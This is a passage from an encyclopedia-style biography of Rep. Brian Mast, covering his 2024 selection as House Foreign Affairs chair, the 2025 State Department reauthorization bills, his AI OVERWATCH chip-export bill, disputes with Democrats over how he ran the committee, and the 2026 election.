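Late reports were common, and by January 2023 Business Insider had counted 78 members of Congress who had broken the same law. A late report does not show that a member traded on inside information, but the timing of the Virgin Galactic purchase raised that question.

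### The jobs he was considered for or wanted

On May 10, 2018, during Mast's first term, the Associated Press reported, citing one source, that Trump was considering him for secretary of Veterans Affairs. Trump had fired the previous secretary, David Shulkin, that March. Mast joined the Veterans' Affairs Committee six days after the report, but he had already wanted that seat, according to Vero News' *Congressman Mast named to Veterans Affairs panel*. Robert Wilkie got the cabinet job and was running the VA when it closed Mast's hospital office.

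In September 2020, Mast told the Washington Examiner, "I want to be chairman of the transportation and infrastructure committee someday", adding that this would not happen immediately. On the House roster that December, he ranked 19th among the Republicans on Transportation and Infrastructure and 11th among those on Foreign Affairs.

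## Selection as chair and the 119th Congress, 2024–2026

Mast became chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee rather than Transportation and Infrastructure. House Republicans chose him in December 2024 over three colleagues who had served longer in Congress, and hardly anyone following the contest had expected it.

### How House Republicans choose a chair

The House Republican Steering Committee, a panel of party leaders and elected members, recommends the party's chairs for most committees. A committee's longest-serving Republican does not automatically get the job. The panel interviews every candidate, including chairs who hope to keep their posts, and holds a secret ballot if more than one person is running. With three or more candidates, the one with the fewest votes drops out after each round until someone has a majority.

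The winner then needs the approval of the Republican Conference, made up of all the party's House members. They can reject the nominee but can't propose their own, so the Steering Committee would have to send another name. The last step is a resolution of the full House, which by long practice nobody opposes. The Congressional Research Service's *Rules Governing House Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures* (2025) describes this process and the party's limit of three consecutive terms for a chair or ranking member.

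Michael McCaul had reached that limit after two terms as ranking member and one as chair. In July 2024 he was seeking a waiver from the Steering Committee, according to Roll Call's *Four vie for top GOP Foreign Affairs spot; McCaul seeks waiver* (2024). Three committee colleagues were running in case he didn't get it: Ann Wagner of Missouri, Joe Wilson of South Carolina and Darrell Issa of California. Mast was not yet in the race. On November 15, ten days after Donald Trump won the presidential election, McCaul said he would not seek the waiver. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) listed Mast that day as the fourth candidate.

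### The vote of December 9, 2024

All three of Mast's rivals had stronger résumés for the post. Wagner was the committee's vice chair and a former ambassador to Luxembourg. Wilson chaired the Middle East subcommittee, and Issa had once led the House Oversight Committee. The Hill's *Florida Republican brings ‘America First’ bent to powerful Foreign Affairs Committee* (2024) pointed out that each had a decade or two of experience in Congress. Mast had eight years, two of them as a subcommittee chairman on Foreign Affairs, and ranked seventh among the committee's Republicans.

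He also differed from them on policy. The other three came from the party's internationalist wing and had voted in April 2024 for a package that included aid to Ukraine. Mast had voted against the Ukraine aid.

Punchbowl News' *Inside how Johnson handled steering and what it means* gives the fullest account of the meeting, based on interviews with about a dozen members of the panel. Many of them went in certain that Wagner would win. She needed 17 votes, and they assumed she already had six, four from Speaker Mike Johnson and two from Majority Leader Steve Scalise. Scalise spoke for her, but Johnson did not. Jack Bergman, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, then endorsed Mast, and Johnson made a remark that members took as approval, though they disagreed about what he said. Some recalled him saying it would be "hard to say no" to Mast's pitch.

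Johnson told Punchbowl that he had been neutral and had warned members not to look to him for cues, but several voted believing he favored a candidate. Mast won a majority against three opponents on the first ballot.

Reporters offered two other explanations:

- **Trump's help:** A single unnamed source told Jewish Insider's *Pro-Israel firebrand Rep. Brian Mast to be next Foreign Affairs chair* (2024) that Trump had personally called members of the panel to press for Mast. Some of The Hill's sources also had the impression that Trump had influenced the result, but one Steering Committee member said Mast "did it all on his own".
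- **Florida's claim to a chair:** Roll Call's *In a surprise, GOP panel recommends Mast to lead Foreign Affairs* (2024) suggested that the panel may have accepted the Florida delegation's wish for a chair, given Trump's ties to the state. Three Florida Republicans on the panel said they had been proud to argue for him.

These explanations are compatible. The evidence is strongest for Johnson's apparent signal, because so many people in the room described it. It is weakest for the calls from Trump, though members who took such a call might not have mentioned it when asked about the meeting.

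The conference approved the choice, and Mast became chair on January 3, 2025. Five days later he made Issa his vice chairman, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2025).

### What the committee controls

House rules give the Foreign Affairs Committee jurisdiction over relations with other countries, the diplomatic service, declarations of war and export controls, among other subjects. It oversees the State Department and oversaw the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most foreign aid until the Trump administration shut it down in 2025. The committee writes export control law, and the Commerce Department decides on licenses for most commercial technology. In the Senate, the Banking Committee handles export controls.

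The committee shapes the State Department mainly through authorization acts, which establish offices in law and define their duties. Congress provides the money separately, through appropriations. It can keep funding an office it has never authorized, and the secretary of state can reorganize or close such an office with few legal obstacles.

### The State Department reauthorization

In a statement his office released on his selection as chair, Mast promised "a comprehensive State Department reauthorization". Congress had last passed one in 2002, though it had since passed narrower laws, including one in 2021, when Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, chaired the committee. Mast argued for a full reauthorization in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at State Department Reauthorization Markup* (2025), saying that Congress had not authorized 85% of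 the department and that its annual budget had grown from $9.5 billion in 2000 to more than $55 billion in 2024.

By then the administration had changed much of what Mast meant to reauthorize. It had dismantled USAID, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had merged or eliminated many of the State Department's offices. Mast's package would write many of these changes into law, which made it far harder for Democrats to support.

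Mast split the work into nine bills so members could oppose one without opposing the rest. The committee debated and amended them on September 17 and 18, 2025. Roll Call's *House panel backs sweeping State Department overhaul package* (2025) reported nearly 26 hours of debate and at least 225 amendments, mostly from Democrats. Saldinger (2025), in *House committee approves State Department restructure in marathon hearing*, reported 36 hours, possibly including breaks. The committee approved all nine bills. The table tracks seven of them.

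| Subject of the bill | Committee vote | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Political affairs (H.R. 5246) | Unanimous | Became law in the annual defense act, December 2025 |
| Management (H.R. 5245) | Unanimous | Became law in the same act |
| Public diplomacy (H.R. 5251) | Unanimous | Became law in the same act |
| Development Finance Corporation, which invests in projects abroad | 28–23 | The same act reauthorized the corporation |
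| Foreign assistance after USAID | 28–23 | Left out of the defense act |
| Economic affairs (H.R. 5248) | Passed, not unanimously | Mast brought it to the House floor in June 2026 |
| General foreign policy (H.R. 5300) | 27–24 | No further action by June 2026 |

Mast himself introduced the general foreign policy bill, the *Department of State Policy Provisions Act* (House of Representatives, 2025), on September 11. It contained the most disputed provision, which, according to Roll Call, would have let Rubio revoke the passports of U.S. citizens he judged to have given material support to terrorism, including through speech. Civil liberties groups objected, and Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat, called it a dangerous attack on First Amendment rights.

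Mast reversed himself within a week of introducing the bill, removing the provision with a manager's amendment, a set of changes offered by the member in charge of a bill. The committee adopted the amendment 28–23, the same split as on the partisan bills. Democrats wanted the provision gone, so they were probably voting against other changes in the amendment.

None of the nine bills became law on its own. In December 2025, Congress put several of them into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that almost always passes. AFSA (2026), the association that represents American diplomats, counts only the three unanimous bills among them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds NDAA Passage with HFAC-led Amendments* (2025) also lists the Development Finance Corporation. According to Mast, the act raised the authorized share of the department from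 under 15% to about 40%.

By Mast's own figures, Congress had still not authorized about 60% of the State Department. It had also acted through the defense bill, as it had for narrower State Department measures in earlier years, instead of passing the stand-alone law he had promised. Still, the act wrote the department's seven regional assistant secretaries and its public diplomacy bureau into permanent law, which is more than most recent chairs achieved.

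On June 8, 2026, Mast asked the House to pass the economic affairs bill under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority (Congressional Record, 2026). The bill would create a bureau for sanctions policy and an office of the chief economist. But that month the bill tracker wtfvote.us' *Department of State Policy Provisions Act* still listed the 27–24 committee vote as the latest action on the general foreign policy bill.

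On June 2, Mast and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Foreign Service Modernization Act after staff from both parties had negotiated the text. The bill would create a reserve corps of diplomats and a five-year pilot program to hire veterans more quickly, and would change diplomats' training and promotion. The committee approved it 38–2.

AFSA called the bill a true compromise but considered parts of it unworkable. One section would have required diplomats who studied a language to serve three tours in a row using it, which could take up to 12 years. Some languages are useful at only one or two posts. In July the committee backed reducing the requirement to two tours through an amendment to a companion bill. AFSA expected negotiators to try to put the result into the next defense act.

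### Advanced AI chips

In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell its powerful H200 chips to China. On December 19, Mast announced a bill to give Congress a say over such sales (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance*, 2025). On January 14, 2026, he held a full committee hearing titled "Winning the AI Arms Race against the Chinese Communist ...". He argued there that the race would directly affect the military balance with China, and that an early lead would grow because AI helps improve other AI (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, 2026).

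The AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) would require a Commerce Department license to export certain advanced chips, re-export them between foreign countries or transfer them within one, according to Ripon Advance's *House Foreign Affairs Committee passes Mast’s AI OVERWATCH Act*. The House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees would have 30 days to review licenses for China and other adversaries and could block them, according to the China Economic Review's *US House passes bill to give Congress authority over Nvidia exports* (2026). That title is wrong, because only the committee had voted. It approved the bill 42–2 on January 21, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Republicans Rich McCormick and Andy Barr voted no, and Issa voted present, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). *Mast bill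 to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, links support from Meeks and other Democrats to the committee's addition of a two-year ban on sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China. The vote sent the bill to the full House, and it will expire unless both chambers pass it before the 119th Congress ends in January 2027.

In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), Mast argued mainly that Nvidia wanted to sell millions of chips to companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which he said worked with China's military. He compared the bill's review process to the one Congress already has for major arms sales. The Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026) quotes its chairman, John Moolenaar, calling the chips foundational to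 economic growth and military power. *Support AI Overwatch Act, Other Key National Security Bills at HFAC Markup* (2026), from the national security advocacy group FDD Action, also urged members to vote yes. Opponents mainly objected that the bill would take a foreign policy decision away from the president. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, opposed it, and Al Jazeera's *US House panel advances bill to give Congress authority* (2026) described a social media campaign against it. The committee's announcement said the bill would write parts of the administration's own H200 rule into law. That is a fair defense of the licensing rules, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a right to block licenses would limit the president. On this issue Mast was more at odds with the White House than with the committee's Democrats.

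### Complaints about how he ran the committee

Mast and Meeks, the ranking member, were on bad terms before Mast took over. Meeks had accused him in committee meetings of using dehumanizing language about Palestinians, and Roll Call noted that their exchanges were often heated and personal. This was unusual for a committee that both parties had traditionally tried to run together. Jim Costa, a California Democrat, told The Hill in December 2024 that he would give Mast the benefit of the doubt.

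The September 2025 bills made the disagreement public. Meeks called the package "a rushed product" that endorsed the administration's damage to the department. A Democratic committee aide complained that the majority had bundled unrelated measures, some with Democratic support, into one general bill that was bound to fail. A Republican aide replied that the meeting had been cordial and that Mast had let Democrats offer amendments all night. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2025) said the package was bipartisan and resulted from nine months of open work that took in more than 2,300 requests from members.

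The complaint about speed has some support, since Mast introduced the almost 250-page general foreign policy bill only six days before the committee took it up. Democrats may have seen drafts earlier, but outside groups had little time to respond to the published text. The aide's prediction was also nearly right, as the bill was still stalled nine months later. "Bipartisan" accurately describes the three bills that passed unanimously, but not the package as a whole.

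Mast handled the diplomats' bill differently in 2026, with the two parties' staffs agreeing on a text first. The meetings were still slow. On June 9 the committee stopped after 11 hours and about 100 amendments with other bills unfinished, and it did not resume until July 22. To protect the compromise, members who wanted to change the agreed bill attached their amendments to the companion bill instead. AFSA called this "certainly abnormal". In July the committee also adopted an amendment to let the secretary of state abolish USAID and take over its functions, which revived one of the main disputes of the year before.

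### The 2026 election and the end of the chairmanship

Mast won his sixth term on November 3, 2026, with 53.9% of the vote against James Martin, a Democrat, and Alexander Cooke, an independent. His share was almost eight points lower than in 2024 and about the same as in 2018, when Democrats also won the House in a midterm under Trump.

Democrats won back the House in 2026, so Mast's chairmanship will end with the 119th Congress in January 2027, after one term. In October, The Jewish Press' *Likely Chair of House Foreign Affairs if Democrats Gain Control Pro-Israel* (2026) named Meeks as his probable successor. By December 6, ABC News' *‘This is only the beginning’* (2026) was calling him the incoming chair. Meeks had questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a closed session the week before, and he promised to continue investigating the company. Under House rules, the new House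 still has to elect him.

Mast could stay on as the committee's senior Republican. The party limits members to three terms as chair or ranking member, and he has used one. But he would need the Steering Committee's recommendation and then the conference's approval, as he did in 2024.
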